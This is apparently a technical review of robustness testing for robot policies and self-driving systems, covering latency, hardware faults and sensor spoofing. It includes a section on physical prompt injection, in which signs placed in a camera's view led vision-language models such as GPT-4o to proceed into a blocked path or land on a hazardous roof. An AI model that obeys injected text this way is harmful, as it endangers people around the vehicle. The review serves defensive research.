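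| Four times as much simulated time | 20.6% | 80.4% |
| New actions at shorter intervals | 80.3% | 89.0% |

More frequent observations restored most of OpenVLA-OFT's performance, while extra time helped it little. π0.5 gained from both, partly because it already computes new actions every five steps. Frequent observation also matters at high rates. At 100 Hz, π0.5 kept 92.9 percent of its clean success in the standard test but only 49.0 percent when it had to carry out each chunk of actions in full.

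Cosmos Policy and LingBot-VA, which predict video along with actions, scored lowest on control rate. Training on video at a fixed frame rate may tie their actions to that rate, but two models are little evidence for this.

### Random errors in movement

A worn gearbox or a rough joint can make a movement differ slightly from the command each time. *RobustVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by adding random noise to every action on the four LIBERO suites, with 50 starting situations per task. The noise averages zero, and its standard deviation sets how strong it is.

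| Model | Noise 0.1 | Noise 0.2 | Noise 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 53.6% | 39.2% | 11.7% |
| π0 | 77.5% | 42.5% | 18.4% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 87.4% | 52.3% | 20.7% |
| RIPT-VLA | 84.7% | 48.1% | 18.8% |
| RobustVLA | 88.5% | 53.1% | 22.7% |

All five models failed in most trials at the strongest noise. RobustVLA, the researchers' own method, continues to train a policy by trial and error in a noisy simulator. It penalizes actions that change sharply after a small change in the observation, as well as large changes in behaviour from one training update to the next. It outperformed OpenVLA-OFT by an average of only 1.3 points. The researchers' analysis includes a term for the noise itself that their method can't remove.

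The models' results differed more when weak noise was combined with rotated images. OpenVLA-OFT completed 69.5 percent of those trials, RIPT-VLA 78.2 percent, and RobustVLA 78.7 percent, or 82.1 percent when its training noise increased gradually. RIPT-VLA, like RobustVLA, learns by trial and error, so much of RobustVLA's gain over OpenVLA-OFT may come from that kind of training and not from the two penalties.

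Random noise is a poor substitute for a systematic fault because many of the random errors cancel, as they do with noisy proprioception. Without correction, 100 random errors of 1 millimetre typically add up to about 1 centimetre, while 100 errors of the same size in the same direction add up to 10 centimetres. Zhang and colleagues leave changes in the robot's dynamics to future work.

### Heavier objects, slippery surfaces and weak motors

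*Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle* (Xu, 2026) tested whether VLA models lift a full mug more slowly than an empty one, as people do. In 23 LIBERO tasks, containers kept their shape but gained the weight of realistic contents, so that one mug went from about 17 to 186 grams. Either the instruction mentioned the contents or the image showed them. The models succeeded less often, and none lifted heavier objects more slowly. Three of the six lifted the heavier object much as they had lifted the original. The other three changed their movements, but in response to the new wording or picture rather than to the weight.

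The same problem can appear on a real arm. In *Force2Act* (2026), robots learned from 50 demonstrations to pivot a block weighing 0.116 kilograms. A policy called ACP succeeded in 18 of 20 trials with that block but only 3 of 20 with one weighing 0.418 kilograms. The paper's new policy, which uses force measurements, succeeded in 19 trials with the lighter block and all 20 with the heavier one. Changing the surface had less predictable effects. When the robots had to press on a box and push it up a 10-degree slope instead of along a flat table, the ForceVLA policy fell from 14 successes to none, while the ManiFlow policy rose from 10 to 17.

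Higher friction can also make a task easier, as it did for all three methods in *PiHand* (2026), which trained a simulated hand to grasp objects. When the objects were four times as heavy, one method lost 11.7 percent of its usual success rate, and the other two lost 52.8 and 67.2 percent. Each method had only one training run, so part of the difference could be chance.

A weak motor is more dangerous in a leg than in an arm because the robot may fall. *FT-WBC* (Zhong, Mai and colleagues, 2026) tested a four-legged Unitree Go2 robot with an arm on its back. In 1,000 randomized simulated trials, the robot walked and then reached for targets with one of its 12 leg joints weakened or disabled.

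One component of their controller uses the last five leg readings to estimate which joint is faulty. Another limits how far the body leans, so that the robot doesn't shift its weight onto the damaged leg. The table gives the share of trials in which the robot stayed upright, averaged over six joints. Robo-Duet is an earlier controller with no provision for faults.

| Controller | Weakened joint | Disabled joint |
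|---|---|---|
| Robo-Duet | 38% | 29% |
| FT-WBC without fault estimates for the legs | 68% | 53% |
| FT-WBC without the limit on leaning | 90% | 70% |
| Full FT-WBC | 92% | 81% |

A real robot then had to pick objects off the ground and place them on tables, with 20 trials per condition. With a locked knee joint and a table 50 centimetres high, it stayed upright in 19 trials and placed the object in 16. At 90 centimetres, it stayed upright in 14 and placed the object in 9. The lower placement rate is partly due to the limit on leaning, which reduces the robot's reach to avoid a fall. These tests all involved only one faulty joint at a time.

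### Domain randomization and its limits

A common way to prepare a policy for such differences is domain randomization, which means training it in many versions of a simulator with randomly chosen properties. For each episode, the simulator draws a set of values ξ for properties such as mass, friction and motor strength, from ranges that the developers have set. Training then looks for the policy π with the best average performance J:

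maximize E<sub>ξ</sub>[ J(π, ξ) ]

A policy that works across the whole range may also work on a real robot whose exact properties nobody has measured.

Minimising average error across hardware conditions can make a policy less accurate on healthy hardware. Suppose a motor either works normally or moves only half as far as commanded, with equal probability, and the policy can't tell which. It has to move a hand 10 centimetres with one command. The command with the smallest average squared error is 12 centimetres. A weak motor then moves the hand 6 centimetres, instead of the 5 it would move with a 10-centimetre command, but a healthy motor overshoots by 2 centimetres.

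*Higher-Order Morphology Priors for Quadruped Reinforcement Learning Under Actuator Degradation* (You, Shamsi and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of trade-off in a simulated Unitree Go1 robot. The researchers trained some policies on healthy robots only and others on a mixture in which 70 percent of episodes had two weak or dead motors. The fault tests used pairs of motors that had not been faulty in training. Hodge-F, the researchers' own network, groups the joints into legs and a body.

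| Network and training | Stayed upright with faults | Speed error when healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network, healthy robots only | 69% | 0.052 |
| Standard network, with faults | 88% | 0.306 |
| Hodge-F, healthy robots only | 60% | 0.056 |
| Hodge-F, with faults | 94% | 0.220 |

Training with faults prevented many falls, but it made healthy robots follow speed commands four to six times less accurately. Every healthy robot stayed upright, so counting only falls would not have revealed this loss of accuracy.

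A policy can avoid some of the compromise if it works out which fault the robot has. In the motor example, one short movement would reveal whether the motor is weak. Zhong and colleagues argue that adding faults to training is far from enough, and their results without fault estimates support this. Training can also help with faults outside the chosen range, since their robot often coped with locked joints after training only on weakened ones. But this isn't guaranteed, and developers still have to decide which properties to vary.

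*LIBERO-RIG* tested randomization by training OpenVLA-OFT on demonstrations replayed with randomly placed cameras. Performance with altered cameras improved on two suites, but invisible faults did as much damage as before. Success on LIBERO-Long under unaltered conditions fell to 69 percent. A second training mixture with more long tasks raised it to 85 percent but lost most of the gains with altered cameras. In the small pilot test used at the time, neither version beat the original model overall.

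Measuring the hardware reduces the need to guess. *Around the World* (2026) reports that, for a four-legged robot weighing 270 grams, bench measurements of the motors cut the simulator's error in joint angle from about 28 degrees to less than 2. But such measurements don't account for later wear.

Another approach estimates the fault while the robot works. *RoboAda* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) leaves the policy unchanged and corrects its commands. A model of the original robot converts each observed movement into the command that would normally have produced it. If the policy commanded 2 centimetres and the hand moved as if the command had been 1, the software estimates that the robot responds at half strength and sends 4 centimetres the next time the policy commands 2. The estimate also allows for the possibility that nothing has changed, which stops the software from reacting to every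 random error.

Five policies averaged 27.8 percent success on LIBERO without the correction and 62.9 percent with it under 11 physical shifts, such as a hidden downward force of 35 newtons, roughly the weight of 3.6 kilograms. The correction needs four to six chunks to estimate how strongly the robot responds, so the first movements still go wrong. The researchers tested it only in simulators.

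## What happens when observations or actions come late?

If a robot hand reaches for a cup that moves at 0.1 metres a second, a 100-millisecond delay leaves the hand 1 centimetre behind. A system can correct for a constant, known delay by using the cup's speed to aim ahead.

No single correction works for a variable delay, also called jitter. Suppose one system's delay is always 100 milliseconds, while another's is 60 milliseconds nine times out of ten and 460 the tenth time. Both have the same average delay, but the cup moves 4.6 centimetres during the longest one. Jitter also distorts estimates of speed. If a camera takes two pictures 100 milliseconds apart and the second arrives 50 milliseconds later than usual, software that uses arrival times will calculate two-thirds of the cup's true speed.

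When a frame is dropped, the system has to continue with the previous one. At ten frames a second, one dropped frame doubles the wait for new information from 100 to 200 milliseconds. Sensor clocks can also be out of sync, so that the software combines readings from different moments as if they were simultaneous, even if each reading arrives promptly. A controller running at the wrong rate is a different kind of fault, because it changes how far each command moves the arm.

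### A simulator that waits for the policy

Most simulated robot tests don't measure the effect of latency because the simulator produces an image, then waits for the policy's output before moving the arm and objects. A policy that takes ten seconds to compute a chunk of actions therefore gets the same score as one that computes the same chunk in ten milliseconds.

*HOMEWARD* (Lyu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measures the effects of delay that such a pause can hide. Its method redraws the image from a displaced camera as the original camera would have shown it. This adds about 0.21 seconds to each query, which the simulator doesn't count. The paper therefore adds a 0.25-second delay in two different ways on LIBERO tasks with displaced cameras.

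In one test, the robot held still for 0.25 seconds at every query, and the success rate with the redrawn pictures changed by −3.7 to +1.2 percentage points. In the other test, the robot never waited, and the policy received images and joint readings that were 0.25 seconds old. The success rate with the redrawn pictures fell by 38 to 70 points. Policies that received the displaced camera's unaltered pictures started with lower scores and lost 15 to 48 points.

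The objects in these tasks don't move on their own, so a pause only delays the task, and Lyu and colleagues did not count pauses toward the time limit. Old readings do more harm because the arm has moved since they were taken. The policy plans from the arm's earlier position and repeats movements the arm has already made. A latency test therefore needs either the robot or its target to move during the computation.

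### Staleness under three schedules

*VLALAGBENCH* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that meets both requirements and compares three schedules for computing action chunks. Let H be the number of actions the robot executes from each chunk and L the inference latency, in control steps. Observation staleness is the average time between capturing an observation and executing an action based on it.

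In synchronous execution, the robot stops while the policy computes. The camera captures an image at step 0, the chunk is ready at step L, and the robot executes its actions at steps L, L + 1, and so on up to L + H − 1. The average age of the observation is

L + (0 + 1 + … + (H − 1)) / H = (H − 1)/2 + L

In asynchronous execution, the robot continues with its old chunk while the policy computes the next one. When that arrives, the robot skips the new chunk's first L actions because their time has passed. The "lazy" version starts computing as late as possible, when L actions remain in the old chunk. This gives the same staleness as synchronous execution, but the robot doesn't pause.

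The "continuous" version starts a new computation as soon as the last one finishes. A new chunk arrives every L steps, so the robot executes only L actions from each one, at ages L to 2L − 1. The average is

L + (L − 1)/2 = (3L − 1)/2

Suppose H is 5, L is 2 and each step lasts 50 milliseconds. Staleness is then 2 + 2 = 4 steps, or 200 milliseconds, with synchronous execution and 2.5 steps, or 125 milliseconds, with continuous execution. A target moving at 0.1 metres a second travels 2 centimetres during the synchronous delay and 1.25 centimetres during the continuous one. The next table applies the formulas to other latencies.

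| Latency | Staleness, synchronous | Time spent paused, synchronous | Staleness, continuous | Computations per second, synchronous and continuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 100 ms | 0% | not applicable | 4.0 and not applicable |
| 50 ms | 150 ms | 17% | 50 ms | 3.3 and 20 |
| 100 ms | 200 ms | 29% | 125 ms | 2.9 and 10 |
| 200 ms | 300 ms | 44% | 275 ms | 2.2 and 5 |
| 250 ms | 350 ms | 50% | 350 ms | 2.0 and 4 |

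Continuous execution with 50 milliseconds of latency uses fresher observations than synchronous execution with no latency, because a synchronous robot executes five actions before it takes another picture. This advantage disappears at 250 milliseconds of latency, and continuous execution always needs more computation.

### Four moving targets

Wen and colleagues adapted four LIBERO tasks so that the target travels around a small closed path at constant speed:

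- release: drop a package of cream cheese into a moving basket
- set-down: place a bowl on a moving plate
- grasping: pick up a bowl from a moving cabinet and put it on a stationary plate
- drawer: open a drawer in a moving cabinet.

The researchers tested π0.5, GR00T N1.7 and MolmoAct2 at nine target speeds from 0.001 to 0.2 metres a second, with 200 runs per condition. They set the latency themselves, at up to 250 milliseconds, so the results don't depend on the speed of their computers. Pauses did not reduce the number of actions a policy could take. The policies had learned from demonstrations with stationary targets and succeeded about 97 percent of the time in the original scenes.

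When π0.5 ran synchronously and the target moved at 0.1 metres a second, 100 milliseconds of latency reduced success from 71.5 to 40.5 percent on set-down, but only from 86.5 to 74.0 percent on grasping. When the targets were almost stationary, even 200 milliseconds of latency changed success by only a few percentage points on all four tasks.

Set-down is sensitive to delay partly because the bowl must land within 3 centimetres of the plate's centre, whereas the basket's opening is 12.2 centimetres wide. Another 200 milliseconds of staleness lets the plate move 2 centimetres, two-thirds of that tolerance. Pauses do harm by making the hand fall behind its target. π0.5 moves the hand at nearly the same pace whatever the target's speed, and with 200 milliseconds of latency the pauses slowed its approach to the basket by 34 percent.

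Synchronous and lazy execution have the same staleness, so comparing them helps to separate these causes. The table shows success on release at 0.1 metres a second with 200 milliseconds of latency, and success on an almost stationary basket without latency.

| Policy | Synchronous | Lazy | Almost stationary, no latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 48.5% | 81.5% | 93.0% |
| MolmoAct2 | 57.0% | 92.0% | 83.0% |
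| GR00T N1.7 | 30.0% | 32.0% | 52.0% |

Removing the pauses helped π0.5 and MolmoAct2 greatly but barely helped GR00T N1.7. Latency is probably not the main cause of GR00T N1.7's low scores with moving targets, because the model already failed about half the time when the basket merely started in an unfamiliar place (last column).

Motion can also make a task easier, as MolmoAct2's higher score with a moving basket shows. When placing a bowl on a plate, it succeeded in 74 percent of runs with the plate almost stationary and in all runs with the plate moving at 0.025 metres a second. When it failed, it tended to leave the bowl on the plate's rim, and a moving plate drags the bowl the rest of the way on.

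Fresher observations helped most with precise placement. With 50 milliseconds of latency and a plate moving at 0.125 metres a second, π0.5 succeeded in 70.0 percent of set-down runs under continuous execution, compared with 51.5 percent under synchronous execution with no latency. A score at zero latency is therefore not an upper limit on a policy's performance.

Asynchronous execution sometimes made the robot less successful. At 250 milliseconds, it reduced success on an almost stationary basket from 93 to 76 percent, while synchronous execution achieved 91 percent. After the first chunk, the asynchronous robot executes only the sixth to tenth actions of each prediction, and these may be less accurate than the first five.

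Wen and colleagues found a similar problem when they tested DynamicVLA, a policy trained on moving objects, in a second simulator. With 120 milliseconds of latency and an almost stationary box, continuous execution succeeded in 73.0 percent of release runs, compared with 99.5 percent for lazy execution. In most failures under continuous execution, the gripper opened while the can was still far from the box.

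### Predicting the loss from a few measurements

Wen and colleagues also propose a formula for predicting success at latencies that nobody has tested. It treats latency as if it made the target move faster. If S₀(v) is the measured success without latency at target speed v, the predicted success is S₀(λv), with

λ = 1 + a × (s − s₀)/s₀ + b × I/H

Here s is the staleness, s₀ is the staleness without latency, and I is the number of steps the robot pauses per chunk. a and b measure how sensitive one policy is to staleness and to pauses on one task. The next table shows the fitted values for π0.5. Its last two columns give the equivalent speed, calculated from those values, of a target that moves at 10 centimetres a second with 100 milliseconds of latency.

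| Task | a (staleness) | b (pauses) | Equivalent speed, synchronous | Equivalent speed, lazy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 0.04 | 0.59 | 12.8 cm/s | 10.4 cm/s |
| Set-down | 0.33 | 0.32 | 14.6 cm/s | 13.3 cm/s |
| Grasping | 0.23 | 0.07 | 12.6 cm/s | 12.3 cm/s |
| Drawer | −0.03 | 1.41 | 15.3 cm/s | 9.7 cm/s |

Wen and colleagues tested the formula by fitting it to runs at 0, 100 and 200 milliseconds of latency and predicting success rates at 50, 150 and 250. The root-mean-square error, which gives large misses extra weight, was 5.7 percentage points for π0.5 and 7.8 for MolmoAct2. Even a perfect formula would have missed by about 4 points because each success rate comes from a limited number of runs. For π0.5, the error grew with latency, from 4.2 points at 50 milliseconds to 7.0 at 250.

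The formula describes GR00T N1.7 poorly. The fitted value of a on set-down is −1.00, which would mean that older observations improve performance. This is probably because the policy performs poorly from unfamiliar starting positions.

Engineers can also use the formula to choose a schedule for a particular computer. Wen and colleagues did this for π0.5 on set-down at 0.075 metres a second, using measured computing times and estimated network delays. They then ran the recommended schedules in the simulator.

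| Computer and connection | Latency | Recommended schedule | Predicted success | Measured success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson AGX Thor on the robot | 73 ms | Continuous, new chunk every 2 actions | used for fitting | 84.5% |
| RTX 4090 nearby, over Wi-Fi | 38 ms | Continuous, new chunk every action | 92.3% | 95.0% |
| Shared H100 over 5G, at most 5 computations a second | 43 ms | Asynchronous, new chunk every 4 actions | 84.5% | 82.0% |
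| H100 in a distant data centre | 218 ms | Lazy, new chunk every 5 actions | 46.1% | 41.5% |

The recommended schedule was the best of those measured in all four cases. The same policy succeeded at the same task in 41.5 to 95.0 percent of runs, depending on where the computation took place. Success rates measured in a paused simulator do not show this difference.

### Latency on real arms

Wen and colleagues checked their findings with the MolmoAct2 model on an SO-101, a small robot arm. A motor pulled the target along a straight 30-centimetre path at 2 or 5 centimetres a second. They tested latencies of 267, 367 and 467 milliseconds, all longer than the model's usual computing time of 209 milliseconds, and ran each condition five times.

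Every run with a stationary target succeeded. When a small bag moved at 2 centimetres a second, the robot grasped it in three of five runs with 267 milliseconds of latency and in none with 467 milliseconds. With 267 milliseconds of latency, the robot dropped the bag into a bowl moving at 5 centimetres a second in two of five runs using synchronous execution, four using lazy execution and all five using continuous execution.

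These results agree with the simulations, but they are weak evidence on their own. If latency or schedule made no difference, a gap of three successes between two sets of five runs, like those above, would appear by chance about one time in six. The tests also include no moving-target runs at low latency, because the model alone takes 209 milliseconds.

A smaller delay can matter when a robot has to correct its movements quickly. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues, 2026) trained policies in simulation to insert a peg, screw in a table leg and push a drawer into its frame. The real robot chose a new action ten times a second without stopping to compute. Its total latency was about 40 milliseconds: 30 for the camera data to reach the computer, 5 for processing and 5 for the policy. A faster policy alone could therefore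 have cut the delay by at most an eighth.

The robot moved smoothly with this total latency. When Yin and colleagues artificially raised the inference latency (the policy's share of the delay) from about 5 to 60 milliseconds, the robot's movements became jerky and its performance dropped substantially. They give no success rates, so the size of the drop is unknown.

Delay can cause jerky movement. Suppose a hand is 1 centimetre to the right of a hole, and at each step it moves left by the whole offset it observes. With current observations, it reaches the hole in one step. If each observation is one step old, it still reaches the hole in one step, but then repeats the correction and overshoots by 1 centimetre to the left. Its offsets repeat in a cycle of 1, 0, −1, −1, 0 and 1 centimetre. Correcting half the observed offset at each step makes the swings die out, but the hand takes longer to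 reach the hole.

### Training a policy to allow for delay

Developers can also train a policy to account for the delay. *Learning to Act While Waiting* (Zhu, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) does this with reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves by trial and error. Models such as π0.5 generate actions by refining random numbers step by step. The method leaves the large VLA model unchanged and adds a small network that learns which starting numbers lead to success.

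This kind of learning fails easily under asynchronous execution. The small network chooses based on an observation taken when the computation starts, but the robot executes the remaining old actions before it begins the new chunk. The same observation can therefore lead to different situations, so a choice may succeed in one run and fail in another, and the network's input contains nothing that explains the difference.

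The remedy, called ARLI, gives the small network two more inputs. One is the list of already planned actions that the robot will execute during the computation, which helps the network anticipate where the arm will be. The other is a newer observation, with a picture taken partway through the computation. The small network can wait for it because π0 needs the starting numbers only after processing the images and instruction, which takes about two-thirds of its computing time.

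Zhu and colleagues tested ARLI on a real two-armed robot that had to plug in a power connector, put a shoe in a bag and place a bag in a certain position. The original policy, a version of π0.5, succeeded about 40 percent of the time. ARLI raised success to nearly 100 percent on all three tasks after 100 to 125 practice attempts, though this figure is rough because the curves average only the last ten attempts. Reinforcement learning without the extra inputs struggled to reach 80 percent on two of the tasks in the same time. A version with the list of old actions but no newer observation did about as well as ARLI on two tasks but failed to reach a high success rate on the third.

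The method also comes with a mathematical guarantee, which requires that deciding early costs little in the task concerned. Let k be the length of a chunk, d the delay in steps, and γ a number slightly below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Let ω be the most that the best possible chunk-based policy can lose at one decision by choosing its next chunk d steps early. The learned policy's total loss, compared with the best policy without delay, is then at most

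ω / (1 − γ<sup>k−d</sup>)

With γ = 0.99, k = 20 and d = 10, the bound is about 10 times ω. If a success is worth 1 and ω is 0.01, the policy loses at most about 0.1. With a delay of 15 steps, the bound doubles to about 0.2. The condition is plausible when the robot moves a bag on a table where nothing else moves, because the old actions largely determine what happens during the delay. It may fail when an object can slip or someone can push it, because an early decision can't account for such events. ARLI's newer observation reduces this problem, but anything that happens after that observation is still too late to affect the current chunk.

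### Delays on the road

A vehicle travels much further during a delay than a robot arm does.

| Delay | Target at 0.1 m/s | Car at 50 km/h | Car at 120 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5 ms | 0.1 cm | 0.16 m | 0.38 m |
| 50 ms | 0.5 cm | 0.7 m | 1.7 m |
| 100 ms | 1 cm | 1.4 m | 3.3 m |
| 300 ms | 3 cm | 4.2 m | 10 m |

*ADPerf* (Pham, Costa and colleagues, 2025) measured how long two widely used driving systems, Apollo and Autoware, take to detect obstacles. The slowest part was detecting objects in three dimensions from lidar data. In Apollo, this also delays the use of camera and radar data, because the software waits for the lidar result before adding them.

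Detection took longer when a scene contained more objects, so a car's latency can increase on crowded streets. Ordinary test data contain few such scenes. The Apollo driving software detected more than 50 obstacles in less than 0.3 percent of nearly 300,000 recorded lidar frames. Pham and colleagues therefore built a tool that makes small changes to lidar scans so that the software detects more objects. The tool is meant to test ordinary performance under load, although attackers can also slow perception deliberately.

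The altered scans increased average latency by up to 11.5 milliseconds and the percentage of dropped frames by 9 percent. The average understates the problem because a short delay can make the system drop a whole frame. A system that processes ten frames a second drops any frame that takes longer than 100 milliseconds, so an extra 11.5 milliseconds will make it drop a frame that normally takes 95. A car at 50 kilometres an hour travels only 16 centimetres in 11.5 milliseconds, but if the system drops a frame, the car travels a further 1.4 metres before the next one. Pham and colleagues found that missing frames also caused significant errors in the predicted paths of other road users. A latency test for vehicles should therefore report how many frames miss the deadline and how many the system drops in a row, as well as the average.

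Unsynchronised clocks can cause errors even when no frame is late. Suppose the lidar and camera clocks differ by 50 milliseconds. A cyclist crossing the road at 5 metres a second moves 25 centimetres in that time, so the camera and lidar place the cyclist at different points. Stationary objects can also be misplaced when the car is turning. At 30 degrees a second, the car turns 1.5 degrees in 50 milliseconds, which shifts the apparent position of a post 40 metres away by about a metre. The software may then treat one post as two objects, or attach the camera's label to the wrong lidar points.

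Neither benchmark isolates this fault, because VLALagBench delays all of a policy's inputs together and ADPerf changes the contents of lidar scans. The calculation gives the size of the displacement but not its effect on detection, which depends on how the software matches data from the two sensors. To measure that effect, a tester can shift one sensor's timestamps in a recorded drive in small steps and leave the other's unchanged.

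## How is resistance to sensor spoofing tested?

Someone who spoofs a sensor can choose the place, time and content of the false signal to suit what the vehicle is doing, whereas disturbances such as fog and worn cables occur regardless of it. Spoofing can therefore do more harm than average performance under random noise suggests.

### Random faults and chosen faults

Let L(δ) be the error that a disturbance δ causes. A test with random faults estimates the average of L, while an adversary looks for its maximum:

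random test: E<sub>δ</sub>[ L(δ) ]; adversary: max<sub>δ</sub> L(δ)

Suppose a disturbance could affect a driverless bus at 1,000 places on its route. At 990 of them the bus misjudges its position by 0.1 metres, and at the other ten by 10 metres. The average error is only 0.2 metres. An adversary needs just one of the ten bad places, but a tester who tries 50 places at random has a 60 percent chance of missing them all.

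Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2025), in *SLAMSpoof*, measured such a gap for software that works out a vehicle's position by matching lidar scans. They simulated a source of false lidar signals beside the route. The average error in the vehicle's position across 200 random source locations was 1.1 metres when the signals obscured real surfaces and 0.7 metres when they added false ones. The errors were 14.1 and 11.0 metres, respectively, when the source was at a location chosen by analysing the route.

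If a camera and its backup lidar each fail 1 percent of the time, independently, both fail together 0.01 percent of the time. This calculation does not hold under attack, because an adversary can target both sensors at once, so their failures are no longer independent. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a systematization of 121 papers on sensor attacks, describes an object designed to go unrecognised by both camera and lidar detection.

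### From a false signal to a braking car

Zhang and colleagues trace how an error passes through a conventional driving stack. In one case, false lidar signals create a vehicle that isn't there, and the car may brake for it if the false vehicle passes through several stages of the stack without being filtered out.

| Stage | What the false vehicle needs | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Its signals pass as real reflections | The lidar rejects pulses that don't match its own |
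| Fusion | The lidar result outweighs the other sensors | A camera shows an empty road |
| Tracking | It reappears over successive frames | The tracker discards brief detections |
| Prediction | Its expected path conflicts with the car's | The software predicts no conflict |
| Planning | It is close enough to require a response | It is too far away or outside the car's path |

A false detection alone therefore doesn't show that an attack would cause a crash. Suppose the lidar detector reports the false vehicle in 80 percent of runs. If half of these detections survive fusion, half of those survive tracking, and a fifth of the detections that survive both lead to braking, the car brakes in 4 percent of runs. A collision also requires another condition, such as a following car that is too close. But an adversary can look for scenes in which these later conditions hold, so the 4 percent figure,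 like the average error, is not an upper limit on the risk.

Zhang and colleagues reviewed 59 attacks on object detection or localization and found that only four had been tested against a system with sensor fusion. Other ordinary design choices can also affect whether an attack works. Apollo, for example, smooths the paths of tracked objects and may skip prediction for those that barely move, so an attack that makes a parked car seem about to pull out could work on a chain of research models and still fail in Apollo.

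Later stages can also amplify an error. Zhang and colleagues shifted a car's estimated position by less than a metre in recorded driving data, and the software then predicted that another vehicle would accelerate toward the car. No real car responded to this prediction, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect on driving.

The analysis is qualitative and gives no probabilities for the stages. It also leaves out systems that use a single network to turn sensor input into actions, such as π0.5, in which a false signal passes through fewer stages before reaching the motors.

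### Satellite positioning and cameras

A false satellite position may send a vehicle down the wrong road or out of its lane. Comparing it with data from wheel rotation, lidar and inertial sensors (which measure acceleration and turning) limits the effect but doesn't remove it, because the satellite position can dominate the combined estimate when the other sources are uncertain. Zhang and colleagues describe an attack that made a car leave the road even though the car combined its sensors this way. They also note that attackers can often control the false position only to within metres, because of noise and limited knowledge of the receiver.

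Misleading patterns or light can cause a camera system to miss an object, detect one that isn't there or misread a sign. These effects are hard to sustain while the car moves, because the camera's view of a printed pattern changes. The consequences also depend on the rest of the system. For instance, failing to recognise a stop sign in the image may not matter if the car's stored map contains the sign.

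### How far lidar spoofing shifted the estimated position

Nagata and colleagues also tested a ground vehicle outdoors with three localization methods. The table gives the resulting position errors.

| Method | Real surfaces obscured | False surfaces added |
|---|---|---|
| KISS-ICP | 8.4 m | 4.8 m |
| A-LOAM | 6.1 m | 4.1 m |
| hdl_localization | 4.2 m | 2.8 m |

All three methods had errors above 4.2 metres, the paper's main result, only when the attack obscured real surfaces. Even the smallest error in the table is large for a car, which only has to drift 0.29 metres on a local road to touch the lane line. However, these are errors in the estimated position, and the experiment didn't measure whether the vehicle left its lane. The methods used lidar alone, and the researchers limited its range to 50 metres so that some parts of the course would be more vulnerable than others.

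The attack worked best in open areas, where the useful landmarks lie mostly in one direction. Its successor, presented in *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026), also works among buildings. The paper simulated false, moving surfaces at 100 places along each of three recorded routes and counted an attack as successful if it caused a position error of at least 3 metres. The new attack succeeded in 87.2 percent of cases on average, compared with 22.8 percent for false surfaces at a fixed distance. Two of the three localization methods also used inertial data, but this second sensor was not enough to protect them.

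In indoor physical tests, the success rate was close to 100 percent for all three methods. Each rate comes from 100 runs, but those runs reprocessed the same recorded data with different random starting values. This shows that the result is stable for those recordings, which is weaker evidence than 100 separate physical attacks.

### Mirrors and the movement of a real car

An attacker can spoof a lidar without sending false laser pulses by using a mirror to redirect the lidar's own. The lidar may then report an object where the road is empty, or receive no reflection from a real obstacle. Glass and wet roads can cause similar errors by accident.

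In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) tested how this effect changes the movement of a car running Autoware. In the largest set-up, Autoware classified a reflection as a car with 74 percent confidence. The real car, driving itself at 8 kilometres an hour on a closed site with a safety driver, stopped for the false obstacle. Depending on the geometry, it stopped well before a turn or braked sharply during it. The researchers report that the car stopped in every successful attack, but this isn't a success rate across all attempts.

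The collisions occurred only in simulation, where a car slowed from over 25 kilometres an hour to a standstill in about a second. The car behind ran into it in all three configurations that Yahia and colleagues list. This result depends partly on how the simulated following car drives, since a larger gap or a faster reaction could prevent the crash.

In another test, a mirror hid a real traffic cone from the lidar, and Autoware's map showed free space where the cone stood. The tests in autonomous mode covered only false obstacles, so they don't show whether the car would have hit a hidden one.

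### Written commands in the camera's view

A misleading sign can redirect a robot even if every sensor works correctly, because the vision-language model that chooses the robot's action treats the words on the sign as an instruction.

*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a small robotic car with another vehicle blocking its way. The correct command was to stop, and the table shows how often the model chose to proceed instead.

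| Model | No sign | Sign on the vehicle ahead | Sign beside the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8% | 92.5% |
| InternVL2.5 8B | 17.4% | 54.3% | 42.1% |

GPT-4o mentioned a possible collision in its written reasoning but still concluded from the sign that it was safe to proceed. The percentages come from photographs from the robot's camera, so they measure commands rather than collisions. A closed-loop simulator test supports them. A drone that otherwise always landed on the safer of two roofs went to the hazardous one in 92 percent of runs when that roof carried a misleading sign.

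In a separate set of simulated landing images, signs in plain colours misled GPT-4o 25.5 percent of the time, while signs with optimised wording and colours misled it 72.8 percent of the time. Seeing a robot ignore one handmade sign therefore reveals little about its resistance. Both models date from 2024 and were not trained specifically for driving, so the rates may not apply to newer or specialised systems.

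Burbano and colleagues discuss defences, such as filtering text out of images or training models to resist it, but test none. A vehicle that ignored all text would also ignore a road worker's sign. They argue that the system has to judge whether an instruction is appropriate in the current situation. Comparing sensors can't determine this, because a lidar would only confirm that the sign exists.

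### Do the sensors agree?

Comparing sensors is more useful when a false signal affects only one of them. D-SLAMSpoof comes with a defence of this kind, called ISD-SLAM. It compares the vehicle's movement according to lidar-based localization with its movement according to inertial sensors, which false laser signals don't affect. The measure of disagreement is

D = w<sub>1</sub> × direction error + w<sub>2</sub> × speed error

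The weights w<sub>1</sub> and w<sub>2</sub> add up to 1, and the developers set them in advance along with an alarm threshold. If D exceeds the threshold, the system discards the lidar-based position and continues from inertial data. It restarts lidar-based localization once the attack ends.

In simulations of two routes not used for tuning, the detector caught 97 percent of the spoofing cases (recall 0.97), and 4 percent of its alarms were false (precision 0.96). Switching to inertial data also prevented large position errors from building up. Nagata and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the weights for an unknown route remains difficult.

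The reported figures don't include a false-alarm rate, and precision can't replace it because precision also depends on the mix of spoofed and clean cases. With 100 of each, the figures would mean 97 correct alarms and about four false ones, a false-alarm rate of about 4 percent. With 900 clean cases, the same four false alarms would be a rate of less than half a percent. Even a low rate can be too high in traffic. A system that checks its sensors ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour, so a rate of 0.1 percent would produce 36 false alarms an hour.

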